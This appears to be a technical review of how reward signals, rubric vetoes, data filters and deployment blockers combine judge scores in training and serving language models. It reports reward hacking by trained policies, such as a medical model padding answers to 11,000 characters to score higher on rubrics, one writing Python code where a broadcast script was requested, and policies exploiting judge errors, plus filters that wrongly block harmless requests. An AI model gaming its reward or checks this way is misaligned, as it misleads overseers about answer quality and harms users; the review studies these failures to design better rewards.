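| Lee and colleagues | Probability that a response is harmful | Graded |
| Su and colleagues, model judges | Probability that an answer matches a reference | Graded on mixed subjects, neither on mathematics |
| Su and colleagues, rules | Overlap in words with a reference | Pass/fail |
| Zhang and colleagues | How well an answer meets each criterion | Finer grades, with a strong judge |
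| Chen and colleagues | Overall factual accuracy from 0 to 10 | Pass/fail |

In these studies, graded rewards did best when the judge answered a narrow question, such as whether a response matched a reference, and worst when style or wording could affect the score. Five comparisons are too few to establish a rule, but the pattern fits the argument about differences near the top of the scale. A higher probability of matching the reference usually means a better response, while the difference between an 8 and a 9 for overall accuracy may reflect only how the response reads.

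### A checker for the band, a reward model for the order

A developer can also combine the two forms. Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid Reinforcement*, did this for mathematics with a method called HERO. A rule checker sorts the answers in a group into accepted and rejected. A reward model then ranks the answers within each set, but its scores can move a reward only within a narrow band. With a band of 0.05 on either side, rejected answers earn between −0.05 and 0.05, and accepted ones earn between 0.95 and 1.05:

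| Answer | Checker | Reward-model score | HERO reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Accepts | 3 | 1.05 | 1.09 |
| 2 | Accepts | 1 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| 3 | Rejects | 4 | 0.05 | −0.90 |
| 4 | Rejects | 0 | −0.05 | −1.09 |

The reward model scores the third answer highest, but that score can't raise it above the answers the checker accepted, because the gate creates larger differences in reward than the weight does.

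Tao and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with the checker alone, the reward model alone, and the combination. The scores are averages over several benchmarks:

| Training problems | Test problems | Checker only | Reward model only | HERO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to check | Easy to check | 58.3 | 56.4 | 62.0 |
| Easy to check | Hard to check | 57.1 | 54.6 | 66.3 |
| Hard to check | Easy to check | 47.4 | 55.1 | 56.8 |
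| Hard to check | Hard to check | 54.2 | 53.7 | 56.5 |

HERO scored highest in every comparison, and on a second, weaker model it beat the better of the two single rewards by about 2 to 6 points. Part of the gain comes from another feature, which gives more weight to prompts where the reward model's scores vary widely. On one hard-to-check benchmark, the checker alone scored 61.0, HERO without this feature scored 69.4, and HERO with it scored 73.2, so the bands alone produced most of the improvement. Replacing the reward model with one ten times as large made little difference.

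Grades helped most among the rejected answers. Grading only those raised the score on hard-to-check problems from 62.2 to 68.4. This fits the lack of signal under pass/fail, where the policy learns nothing from a group if the checker rejects every answer in it. Some rejected answers are also correct but badly formatted, and the reward model can give those higher grades.

The bands offer less protection in such groups than their width suggests. Suppose the checker rejects four answers and the reward model scores them 4, 3, 1 and 0. HERO's rewards are then 0.05, 0.025, −0.025 and −0.05. If training divides by the standard deviation, as standard GRPO does, the advantages are 1.26, 0.63, −0.63 and −1.26. The top answer has a larger advantage than the best accepted answer in the earlier table, and only the reward model's scores separate it from the other three. If all four answers are wrong, the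 policy learns to write the kind of wrong answer that the reward model scores highly.

Tao and colleagues found that a band of 0.05 worked best for problems that are easy to check, while bands of 0.1 or 0.2 worked better when the training set mixed easy-to-check and hard-to-check problems. Under standard GRPO, the band's width affects only groups that contain both accepted and rejected answers. A developer who wants the band to limit the reward model's influence in every group can subtract the group's mean without dividing by its standard deviation. The top answer in the rejected group would then have an advantage of 0.05, compared with 0.55 for the top answer in the mixed group.

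## Combining several criteria by veto or by weighted sum

For open-ended tasks with no answer key, such as medical advice, developers often write a **rubric**, a list of criteria with a weight for each. A language-model judge checks which criteria an answer meets, and a formula combines the verdicts into one reward. The usual formula is a weighted sum, which adds the weights of the criteria met and divides by the total weight. A developer can also make a criterion a veto, so that an answer that fails it gets a reward of zero.

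Consider a question about chest pain. Advice to call an ambulance is critical and has a weight of 3. Nine minor criteria, such as explaining a medical term, have a weight of 1 each. Answer A meets all the minor criteria but never mentions an ambulance, while answer B gives the critical advice and meets four minor criteria:

| | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Critical criterion (weight 3) | Fails | Meets |
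| Minor criteria met (weight 1 each) | 9 | 4 |
| Weighted sum | 9/12 = 0.75 | 7/12 = 0.58 |
| Weighted sum with a veto | 0 | 0.58 |

Under the sum, the minor criteria compensate for the critical one, and the answer that omits the ambulance wins. The veto reverses the order.

With this protection, an answer loses more when the judge wrongly fails it on the critical criterion. If that happens to answer B one time in ten, B loses its whole score each time under the veto, for an average loss of 0.058. Under the sum, it loses only the criterion's quarter of the total, for an average loss of 0.025.

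A large weight penalizes false failures almost as much as a veto does. Any weight above 5 puts B ahead of A, and above 9, all the minor criteria together can't outweigh the critical one. At a weight of 10, the same false failures lower answer B's score by 0.053 on average, so most of the loss comes from giving the criterion priority. But a large weight keeps more information for training. Answer A scores 0.47 instead of zero, so the policy can still learn from differences among answers that all fail the critical criterion.

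Each added veto makes it more likely that a good answer will wrongly fail. If each of ten vetoes wrongly fails a perfect answer 5 percent of the time, and the errors are independent, a perfect answer passes all ten only about 60 percent of the time. In a GRPO group of eight perfect answers, about three would score zero, and training would push the policy away from them. For 95 percent of perfect answers to pass, each veto could wrongly fail only about 0.5 percent of them. If the ten criteria were instead summed with equal weights, a 5 percent error rate on each would lower a perfect answer's score by only 5 percent on average.

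A veto also increases the policy's gain from a false acceptance. If the judge wrongly passes answer A on the critical criterion, A's score rises from 0.75 to 1 under the sum, but from 0 to 1 under the veto. A policy that learns to exploit the judge's errors on that criterion therefore gains four times as much under the veto.

### Three early designs

Before rubrics became common, developers faced the same choice with two scores, one for helpfulness and one for safety. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) used only one of the two at a time. The reward was the safety score if the prompt was likely to draw an unsafe answer or if the safety score was below 0.15, and the helpfulness score otherwise. Helpfulness couldn't compensate for a very low safety score, but unlike a veto, this rule still gave unsafe answers graded rewards.

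In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) maximized helpfulness subject to a limit on average harm, using a self-adjusting penalty like the one in the section on thresholds. Because the limit applies to the average, harmless answers to some prompts can offset a harmful answer to another.

In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI used a weighted sum. They had a language model check whether short statements about an answer were true, such as that it contains a judgmental remark. They added the weighted results to a helpfulness score, and fitted the weights so that the total ranked good answers above bad ones in a set of examples. Safety therefore depends on the fitted weights being large enough for the answers the policy later writes.

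### A rising score and worse answers

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) measured what compensation does in training. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on medical questions, using a weighted sum of about 30 criteria per question as the reward. They then measured the trained model's coverage and appropriateness. Coverage was its score on HealthBench, a medical benchmark with a detailed rubric for each question. Appropriateness was its score on separate criteria that doctors wrote and training never used, such as whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly.

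Coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Appropriateness fell in all three training runs and also with the larger Qwen3-8B. The average answer grew from about 3,000 to 11,700 characters. When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever", the trained policy replied with 10,890 characters and failed both of the doctors' criteria, one of which warns against wordy emergency referrals. Two judges that saw no rubric also preferred the untrained model's medical answers, in 66 and 94 percent of the pairs they decided.

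The researchers could see the incentive before any training. They edited the untrained model's answers to 300 medical cases and recorded how the reward changed, in points out of 100:

| Edit | Weighted sum | Same criteria in groups | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name a relevant item without discussing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
| Recommend an unnecessary high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
| Delete the key advice | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 |
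| Paraphrase | +1.1 | +1.1 | +1.0 |

Under the weighted sum, a policy could delete the key advice, name one extra item and score about 6 points higher. Any developer with a rubric and a judge can run this test.

The "groups" in the table work like small vetoes. Each group earns its combined weight only if all of its criteria hold. The paper derives how much the expected reward rises as the policy becomes more likely to meet one criterion. Under the weighted sum, the rate is the criterion's share of the total weight. Under grouping, it is

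(group's weight / total weight) × (probability that the rest of the group holds)

Suppose 20 criteria of equal weight are split into four groups of five, and a group counts only if all five criteria are met. Under the sum, meeting a criterion adds 0.05 to the score. Under grouping, it adds an average of 0.25 × 0.5⁴ = 0.016 if the policy meets each of the other four criteria in the group half the time, and 0.20 if the policy meets each of them 95 percent of the time. Grouping therefore gives little reward for isolated facts and a lot for completing a group. Even a critical criterion can add little while the rest of its group is failing, which may be why grouping didn't make deleting the key advice lower the score more in the test above.

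The formula assumes that the criteria are independent, and the training runs don't confirm the formula. Groups that were one criterion short at the start were the most likely to be complete by the end, as the formula predicts, but this also happened under the weighted sum.

### What the controls rule out

The full method, ProRubric, goes further than grouping. A language model sorts the criteria into two to five groups before training, rewrites each group as a single description, and adds a failure clause. For a car-accident victim with neck and abdominal pain, for example, one group fails if the answer presents the situation as non-urgent. The judge then gives one verdict per group. The researchers compared this with several alternatives:

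| Training reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, critical criteria tripled | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Weighted sum, shorter answers | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Same criteria in groups, wording unchanged | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| One overall score from 1 to 10 for the checklist | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| ProRubric with partial credit for each group | 36.3 | 35.1 |
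| ProRubric with a single group | 36.9 | 33.5 |

Grouping the criteria without changing a word recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness. Making answers 42 percent shorter recovered almost none, so length alone doesn't explain the fall.

Tripling the weight of the critical criteria didn't help either, but this was a mild test. These criteria made up 13.5 percent of the rubric. If all the weights started equal, tripling would raise their share to less than 40 percent, so a policy could still earn most of the reward without meeting them. The result doesn't rule out that much larger weights would help.

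The table also doesn't show that hard gates work better than graded scores. Partial credit for each group worked as well as pass/fail, and so did one overall score for the whole checklist. None of the better rewards gives separate credit for each small item. With a single pass/fail group of criteria, every answer received the same reward in about two thirds of the sampled sets, which probably explains the lower coverage.

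Gaps in the rubric matter about as much as the aggregation, which the paper identifies as the problem. When the researchers added one criterion, that the answer stay in scope and suit the user, appropriateness rose from 26.0 to 34.2 with the weighted sum and from 36.8 to 43.1 with ProRubric. They left it out of their method because it nearly duplicates the doctors' criteria.

Even with that addition, the policy still scored well below the untrained model's 54.1. ProRubric adds up the scores of its groups, so extra material still raises the total, and the policy's answers averaged 9,800 characters. Adding a KL penalty worked better. With a moderate penalty, ProRubric reached 48.0 for appropriateness and 30.5 for coverage, compared with 27.9 and 27.7 for the weighted sum with the same penalty. With a stronger penalty, both policies stayed close to the untrained model and learned little.

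The size of the fall depends on the judge. The scores above came from DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which agreed with doctors a little less than doctors agreed with one another. With a judge from the same family as the training judge, the fall under the weighted sum was only 8 points instead of 28.

The effect also varies by subject. In a separate test with four general criteria for appropriateness, the changes from the untrained model were:

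| Subject | Weighted sum | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | −28.9 | −15.6 |
| Science | −11.2 | −3.7 |
| Dialogue | −7.1 | −0.3 |
| Writing | +16.0 | +24.3 |

Science rubrics ask for things like derivations, and a policy can't meet those criteria just by naming a term. Changing only the aggregation recovered at most 3.2 points on science, while ProRubric's rewritten groups recovered 7.5. It isn't clear that the science answers got worse. Of the two judges that saw no rubric, one preferred the trained policy's answers in 99 percent of decided pairs, and the other preferred the untrained model's in 90 percent. The researchers don't know why writing improved. Compensation does less harm when users want breadth, and the weighted sum scored slightly higher than ProRubric on ResearchQA, which rewards complete surveys of the literature.

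### Soft dependence and hard gates

Some criteria deserve credit only if another criterion holds. Citing evidence, for example, is worth little if the evidence is false. Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*, mapped such dependencies in each rubric before training. Their method, GEAR, then reduces a criterion's score according to how likely it is that its prerequisite failed:

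adjusted score = *p* × (*q* + (1 − *q*)λ)

Here *p* is the judge's score for the criterion, *q* is the probability that the prerequisite holds, and λ is the share of credit the answer keeps if it doesn't. GEAR sets λ to 0.6 for a weak prerequisite, 0.2 for a strong one, and 0 for a criterion that applies only when the other holds. Suppose an answer scores 0.9 for citing evidence but only 0.3 for accuracy, which is a strong prerequisite. GEAR counts the evidence score as 0.9 × 0.44 = 0.40. A weighted sum would count the full 0.9, and a hard gate would count it as 0.

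Lv and colleagues trained two models with each rule, keeping the criteria, judge and data the same. The average scores on three benchmarks were:

| Rule | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 66.4 | 66.6 |
| Hard gate on prerequisites | 64.0 | 64.1 |
| GEAR | 72.6 | 73.9 |

This is direct evidence against hard gates between criteria, but the gate in this experiment was severe. Even when the judge scored both a criterion and its prerequisite at 0.5 or higher, the gate kept only 19 percent of the credit on average. A more lenient gate might have done better. The benchmarks also use rubrics, so their scores could rise while the answers get worse, as coverage did in the medical experiment. In a blind comparison, people preferred GEAR's answers to the weighted sum's in 73 percent of decided pairs, which partly addresses this concern, but the comparison didn't include the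 hard gate.

A developer can get much of the benefit by keeping the weighted sum and writing each prerequisite into the text of the criterion that depends on it. When Lv and colleagues tried this, it scored 70.2 across both models, compared with 66.5 for the original sum and 73.3 for GEAR. But the dependencies have to be right. When they were randomly rearranged, the policy did slightly worse on HealthBench than with the plain sum.

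### Vetoes against specific tricks

Vetoes have done better as a defence against reward hacking. *CARE* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) updates the rubric during training. At each step, a judge compares the policy's highest-scoring answer with a reference answer from GPT-4.1. If the policy has earned its score through a trick, the judge rewrites the criterion or adds a veto against the trick. In one case, a user wanted a sports broadcast script, but the rubric required only a script, and the policy wrote Python code. The judge added a veto on anything other than a broadcast script.

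To test the veto itself, Li and colleagues kept the added criteria but averaged them with the others. They also tried vetoes that the judge wrote without seeing a reference answer. The results for Qwen2.5-7B on three tests of instruction following were:

| Reward | Arena-Hard | InfoBench | FollowBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original rubric | 2.0 | 81.2 | 62.8 |
| Added criteria averaged in | 3.4 | 80.8 | 63.4 |
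| Added criteria as vetoes | 5.3 | 82.9 | 64.4 |
| Vetoes written without a reference answer | 4.4 | 77.4 | 59.3 |

The vetoes beat averaging on all three benchmarks, though only by 1 to 2 points. With averaging, a policy can keep using a trick that lowers its score on one criterion if it makes up the loss with higher scores on others.

The last row shows the results of training with unreliable vetoes. People agreed with 99 percent of the judge's decisions about tricks when it had a reference answer, but with only 67 percent when it didn't. Training with the less reliable vetoes produced a worse policy than training with the original rubric on two of the three benchmarks. No run averaged the same criteria into the score for comparison, so some of the damage may come from the bad criteria themselves rather than from their use as vetoes. But a mistaken veto takes away a good answer's whole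 score, so it is likely to do more harm than a mistaken criterion in a sum.

### Essential criteria first

A rubric can also use a gate for its essential criteria and a weighted sum for the rest. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this for questions about images. An answer's reward is the weighted sum of its scores on all criteria, but the reward becomes zero if any essential criterion scores below 0.5, or if two or more essential criteria get only partial credit. An answer with essential scores of 1, 1 and 0.5 passes, while one with 1, 0.5 and 0.5 gets zero. Allowing one partial score prevents a single small mistake by the judge from reducing a good answer's reward to zero.

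To make small differences count, Yu and colleagues stretch the scores within each group of answers before applying the gate, which weakens this protection. If every answer scores between 0.92 and 0.99 on a criterion, the lowest becomes 0.5 and the highest 1. An answer that scores 0.92 on two essential criteria could then earn zero because another answer scored 0.99 on both. A developer could avoid this by applying the gate to the original scores.

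The method beat training on final answers alone by 0.8 to 1.7 points, averaged over 15 benchmarks. No experiment removed only the gate, so its share of the gain is unknown. Yu and colleagues did test the design's rule checker. Where possible, a language model only extracts a value from the answer, and the checker compares it with a target that the model can't see. On answers written to fool the judge, the false acceptance rate was 18.0 percent with the checker and 21.2 percent without it. Accuracy on ordinary answers was about 95 percent either way, so testing only those answers would not have shown the difference. The difference matters most for essential criteria, where a single false acceptance can let an answer earn points on all the other criteria.

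*VeriGate* (2026) sets a similar priority for reasoning problems, using scores for individual steps only when every answer fails. As with HERO, those scores alone then determine what the policy learns.

*RUBAS* (Loye, Su and colleagues, 2026) limits each veto to one part of the reward for AI agents that use tools. The reward is a weighted sum of four parts: choice of tools, inputs to those tools, safety of the final response, and helpfulness. Violating a non-negotiable criterion brings a penalty for the part it belongs to, while the other three still count. The paper compares this with a reward that multiplies yes/no checks, so that failing any check gives zero. On Qwen3-8B, the average risk score over four safety benchmarks fell from 52.7 to 15.9 percent with the sum and to 24.2 percent with the product, and the two trained models were about equally good at using tools. On GLM-4.7-Flash,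 training with the product left the model unable to use tools at all. But the product also checked less, mainly whether the agent refused or called a permitted tool, so the comparison is only weak evidence against multiplying.

### The weights a judge really applies

A weighted sum may not give criteria the importance the developer chose. Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, define a criterion's gain as the judge's average score for answers that meet the criterion minus the average for answers that don't. The criterion's effective weight is its stated weight times this gain.

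For yes/no verdicts, the gain is Youden's index, *J*. Suppose the judge has a *J* of 0.3 on the ambulance advice, which has a weight of 3, and 0.9 on each minor criterion, which has a weight of 1. Each of the ten criteria then has an effective weight of 0.9. This could easily happen, because it is harder to judge whether urgent advice is clear enough than whether an answer explains a term.

Dividing each criterion's score by its gain would make the effective weights match the stated ones. Fan and colleagues tried this using the true labels, and it usually made the rankings worse. For one judge, the share of answer groups ranked entirely correctly fell from 75.3 to 70.3 percent, partly because dividing by a small gain magnifies the judge's noise. Turning the scores into yes/no verdicts lowered the share much further, to 31.4 percent, because such verdicts produce many ties. Their method, which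 ranked answers better than the others they tried, keeps graded scores but clips the extremes to limit how much any one criterion can change the total.

These tests treat every criterion as equally important, so they don't compare sums with vetoes. But a low *J* on a critical criterion is a problem for both. In a sum, the criterion counts for too little, and as a veto, it rejects many good answers or lets many bad ones through. Clearer wording or a better judge for that criterion would help in either case.

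## Selecting training data by discarding, weighting or labelling it

A developer can use a judge's scores to discard, weight or label training data. Suppose a classifier gives a paragraph a 0.7 probability of being toxic. The developer can discard the paragraph, which is a gate, or give it 0.3 of the normal influence on training, which is a weight. The developer can also label the paragraph by putting a marker that means "toxic" in front of it. The model then still learns from the text but associates it with the marker, which the developer leaves out when the model writes for users.

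If a harmless paragraph is wrongly rejected, discarding loses all of it and weighting loses most of it. Labelling keeps the whole text but makes the marker a little less accurate. If a toxic paragraph is wrongly accepted, the harm is about the same under all three treatments, because the model trains on the paragraph as if it were clean.

### Weighting a vote

Liao, Röhrich and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test of weighting against discarding in *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*. They trained models on mathematics problems without an answer key. The model writes 64 answers to a problem, and the most common final answer becomes the key. Answers that match the key get a reward of 1, and the rest get 0. If the most common answer is wrong, the model learns to repeat it.

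To prevent this, the researchers added a checker, a small language model that writes a Python program to recompute the answer. An answer that passes the check gets ω votes, and one that fails gets a single vote. At ω = 1 the checker has no effect. As ω grows, the vote approaches a filter that discards every failed answer.

Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scored 7.7 percent on the AIME 2024 competition. Training with the plain vote raised this to 15.8 percent, and the weighted vote (ω = 5) raised it to 20.8 percent. A weight of 2 came within 0.4 points of that, and a weight of 10 did about as well. Filtering was less reliable than weighting. The weighted vote beat the plain one in all 15 combinations of model and benchmark, but most gains were smaller than the five points on AIME, which amount to one and a half of its 30 problems.

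The checker was poor. Its verdicts were right 73 percent of the time, and it passed only about half of the correct answers. If one answer in six was correct, rejecting everything would have been right more often, 83 percent of the time. On the same assumption, a pass multiplied the odds that an answer was correct by 2.3, from 1:5 to about 1:2.2. A pass was therefore useful evidence, but a filter accepts every passing answer as correct, and more than two thirds of them would still have been wrong.

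Suppose eight of ten attempts give the right answer but none of them passes the check. The other two give the same wrong answer, and one of those passes:

| | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 8 | 2 |
| Attempts that pass | 0 | 1 |
| Votes at ω = 1 | 8 | 2 |
| Votes at ω = 5 | 8 | 6 |
| Votes at ω = 10 | 8 | 11 |
| Votes after filtering | 0 | 1 |

Filtering leaves only the wrong answer, while any weight below 7 keeps the right one. If the checker's errors were independent, it would fail all eight correct answers only about 0.3 percent of the time. But a checker that can't turn a problem into code will tend to fail every answer to it. Gupta and Joshi cite a correlation of 0.53 between checker failures on answers to the same problem, though the problem's difficulty may explain part of that correlation.

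The weight affects only which answer becomes the key, and the reward is still pass/fail. If the wrong answer wins the vote, the eight correct attempts get a reward of 0 and the two wrong ones get 1, however close the vote was.

Weighting also doesn't help when the checker provides no evidence. With a checker of only 0.5 billion parameters, a model of the same size averaged 14.3 percent over three benchmarks using the weighted vote and 15.7 using the plain vote. The checker often copied the answer it was supposed to recompute. A reliable checker helps far more. On logic puzzles that a solver program could check, the weighted vote raised accuracy from 52.1 to 78.5 percent, while the plain vote lowered it to 48.6.

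The value of a check also depends on how divided the vote is. *Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2026) had a model check its own answers. On problems where the most common answer had few votes, the checks improved the accuracy of the answer key by up to about 5 points. Where the vote was less divided, they made almost no difference. The method therefore lets the checker choose the key only when the vote is badly split, and skips the problem if no answer passes. Discarding a problem this way loses one training example, whereas a wrong key trains the model towards a mistake.

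### Soft labels for pairs of answers

When a judge compares two answers, the training label itself can be soft. If the judge gives one answer a probability *q* of being better, and the reward model scores that answer *d* points above the other, training can minimize

−*q* log σ(*d*) − (1 − *q*) log σ(−*d*)

The loss is lowest when σ(*d*), the reward model's probability, equals *q*. That happens at a lead of 0.41 points for a label of 0.6 and 2.2 points for a label of 0.9. With a hard label of 1, the loss has no minimum, so training keeps pushing the lead wider.

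In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic had a language model choose the less harmful of two answers and used its probabilities as training labels. These soft labels worked better than choices rounded to 0 or 1. But when the model reasoned before choosing, its probabilities were nearly always close to 0 or 1, so the researchers clamped them to between 0.4 and 0.6. This worked better than a looser clamp of 0.2 to 0.8. Without clamping, the policy learned to give more extreme responses.

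Almost every clamped label is either 0.4 or 0.6, so clamping can't recover how uncertain the judge was. It mainly limits the size of the leads. Suppose the judge prefers answers with one feature in 90 percent of comparisons and those with another in 99 percent. The reward model would learn leads of about 2.2 and 4.6 points from hard labels, but 0.32 and 0.40 from clamped ones. The order stays the same, but a quirk that the judge almost always favors no longer adds twice as much reward as an advantage it favors less consistently.

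Later work applied soft labels to direct preference optimization, which trains the policy on pairs without a separate reward model. Here *d* measures how far training has shifted the policy towards one answer and away from the other. Mitchell's 2023 note on noisy preferences uses the loss above. Furuta and colleagues (2024), in *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels*, instead use

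−log σ((2*q* − 1)*d*)

At the start of training, a pair labelled 0.6 pushes the policy a fifth as hard as a pair labelled 1 under either loss, and a pair labelled 0.5 has no effect. The label therefore works as a weight, so a judge's low-confidence errors about which response is better do less damage. Later in training, a pair labelled 0.6 starts to push the policy back under Mitchell's loss once *d* passes 0.41, while under the other loss its push only fades. Furuta and colleagues found that their soft labels trained better policies than hard ones, especially when many of the labels indicated only moderate confidence.

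### Three treatments of web text

Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, compared all three treatments on the text a model learns from first. They trained models with 124 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards, to avoid toxic text, personal information or badly formatted Python code. An automatic scorer rated every sentence or line, and the treatments used the scores as follows:

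- **Discarding** dropped documents with a low average score and repeated the others to make up the difference.
- **Labelling** put a "good" or "bad" marker before each sentence. When the model wrote text, it started from the "good" marker.
- **Weighting** multiplied a sentence's influence on training by e^(R/β), where R is its score and β sets how steeply the influence falls.

Labelling gave the best balance between reducing unwanted text and keeping general ability. It cut the average toxicity of the model's text from 0.0141 to 0.0011, and the model did about as well on language benchmarks as one trained normally. Discarding also greatly reduced unwanted text and did best on Python formatting, but on two of the three tasks it reduced general ability more than any other method. Weighting reduced unwanted text only slightly and clearly reduced general ability.

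Weighting may have done poorly because the model is still trained to imitate sentences with low weights. For toxicity, R is minus the probability that the sentence is toxic. If β is 1, a sentence with a probability of 0.9 has about 40 percent of the influence of a clean one, and nothing in training discourages the model from writing like it. If β is 0.1, its influence falls to about 0.01 percent, almost the same as discarding it. The marker, by contrast, labels the kind of text the model is reading.

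The comparison is slightly biased towards labelling. As the thesis *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) points out, the filter applied its threshold to whole documents, while the labels applied theirs to smaller pieces. The filter therefore discarded good sentences along with bad ones, and a more precise filter might have done less harm.

### Removing dangerous knowledge

Labelling is a poor way to keep a model from learning something. Training on labelled instructions for a weapon still teaches the model those instructions, and a user may find a prompt that gets them out. For this reason, recent work on dangerous knowledge has mostly used filters.

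O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, after removing text related to biological threats. Their first filter was a list of 6,178 technical terms, and it flagged any document that contained at least two of them. On a labelled test set, it caught 98 percent of the relevant documents, but only 44 percent of the documents it flagged were relevant. In some runs, a classifier then reviewed the flagged documents and returned the harmless ones. The table compares three models. The final stage is the last 50 billion tokens, which include more scientific text, and guessing would score 25 percent on the threat questions:

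| Filter | Removed, main stage | Removed, final stage | Threat questions | General benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Word list | 8.4% | 9.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Word list, with classifier in the final stage | 8.4% | 5.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |

Both filters lowered the model's scores on these questions to close to chance, with no clear loss of general ability. Scores fell less on a multiple-choice version, where a model can compare the options, from 43.0 to about 35 percent. The filtered models also resisted 10,000 steps of further training on threat-related text, more than ten times as many steps as models with safeguards added after training. But they could still use dangerous information that appeared in the prompt.

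The classifier's threshold was 0.0105. If the score were calibrated, that threshold would imply that keeping a dangerous document is about 94 times as bad as losing a harmless one, but the researchers chose it because it removed about 5 percent of the final-stage data. A threshold of 0.5 would have removed 0.9 percent of the main-stage documents instead of 8.4 percent. If the classifier was roughly right, about eight in nine of the documents the word list removed were harmless. The training run replaced the removed documents by repeating a little of the remaining text.

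*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar experiment at Anthropic, covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. With a threshold of 0.939, accuracy on harmful questions fell from 33.7 to 30.8 percent. Guessing would score 25 percent, so the filter removed a third of the model's advantage over guessing. None of the tests of harmless abilities showed a significant drop. When the filtering was too aggressive, the main loss was in ordinary chemistry and biology.

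The two thresholds apply to scores from different classifiers, so they don't show that Anthropic's filter was far more lenient. The same score also corresponds to a lower risk when harmful text is rarer than it was in the calibration data, as explained in the section on thresholds. The share of data removed would be easier to compare, but Chen and colleagues don't report it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) notes that developers' documentation often leaves it out.

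Chen and colleagues also found that the classifier with the best test score made a poor filter. A prompted version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet had an F1 of 0.96 on synthetic documents, compared with 0.94 for a much smaller fine-tuned model. But when they added Sonnet as a second filter after the smaller model, the model trained on the filtered data scored slightly higher on weapons knowledge than one trained on unfiltered data. They suspect this happened because real web documents differ too much from the synthetic ones.

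A filter can also remove individual tokens instead of whole documents. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed medical knowledge, a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, while trying to preserve knowledge of biology. One version hid the medical tokens from the model. Another left them visible as context but didn't train the model to predict them. For the same loss of medical ability, filtering tokens harmed the model's knowledge of biology less than filtering documents did.

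The difference was large in the biggest models, which had 1.8 billion parameters. A model trained on unfiltered text could match the document-filtered model at predicting medical text with about 1/30 of the computing power, and could match the model with hidden tokens with less than 1/7,000. The model with hidden tokens also learned to refuse medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, and it didn't refuse ordinary requests any more often. The document-filtered model refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones.

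### Items that the filter misses

Filters are sensitive to false acceptances, because a model can learn a fact from a few documents. When Rathi and Radford randomly flipped some of their classifier's labels, even a small increase in errors made the filter much less effective. A lower threshold can compensate by removing more of the unwanted text. It also removes more good text, which made the models worse at everything, but the researchers argue that a large enough model can learn the wanted abilities from what remains.

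Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, used labels to make an unwanted topic removable after training. They set aside a small part of the network for that topic. Text labelled as being about the topic can change only this part, and text labelled "safe" trains the network with this part switched off. Text with an uncertain label can change the whole network. After training, the developer sets the reserved part to zero, which removes most of what the network learned about the topic.

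The method tolerates missed items because unlabelled text on the unwanted topic mostly changes the reserved part of the network, which already handles that topic. A test with English and Spanish stories compared this method with filtering as a way to remove Spanish. The model's knowledge of Spanish rose quickly under filtering when even a little Spanish text got through. That knowledge rose more slowly with the reserved part, but the model was somewhat worse at English than with filtering.

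In a second test, they removed knowledge of biology from a model trained on Wikipedia. The new method gave a better balance between removing biology and keeping other knowledge than either a narrow or a broad filter, but it needed about 6 percent more computing power to reach the same general ability. These models had at most 254 million parameters, so the advantage may not hold for larger ones.

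### When discarding is the better choice

Discarding works best when good data is plentiful, because the lost items are easy to replace. Chen and colleagues drew their filtered data from a larger pool, so both models trained on the same number of examples. In the AIME experiment, good items were scarce. If only ten of 64 answers are correct and the checker rejects five of those ten, the developer can't replace the lost five with answers from elsewhere.

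The choice of method also depends on whether the harm comes from a few items. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that precise scientific knowledge comes from a small share of documents, while a tendency such as toxicity can arise from many kinds of text. This would explain why earlier studies found that models trained on less toxic text were sometimes easier to provoke into harmful answers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) likewise concludes that filtering seems to work better on broad areas of knowledge than on narrow behaviors. Labelling is useful for behaviors because the model can learn to recognize what it should avoid.

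The hardest cases are texts that teach both harmful and useful skills. A report on a software flaw can help an attacker exploit the flaw and a defender repair it, so a filter that removes all such reports will also make the model worse at defence. A better classifier can't solve this problem, because the reports are both harmful and useful.

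## Blocking outputs and actions in deployed systems

Suppose users send a chatbot a million requests, and 100 of them are harmful. If a filter blocks 95 percent of the harmful requests and 0.1 percent of the rest, it blocks 95 harmful requests and about 1,000 harmless ones, so fewer than one in ten of the requests it blocks are harmful.

The same filter would look almost perfect on a test set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests, where 99.9 percent of its stops would be right. In real use, catching all 100 harmful requests would raise the share of correct stops only from 8.7 to 9.1 percent, while cutting the false rejection rate to 0.01 percent would raise it to 49 percent.

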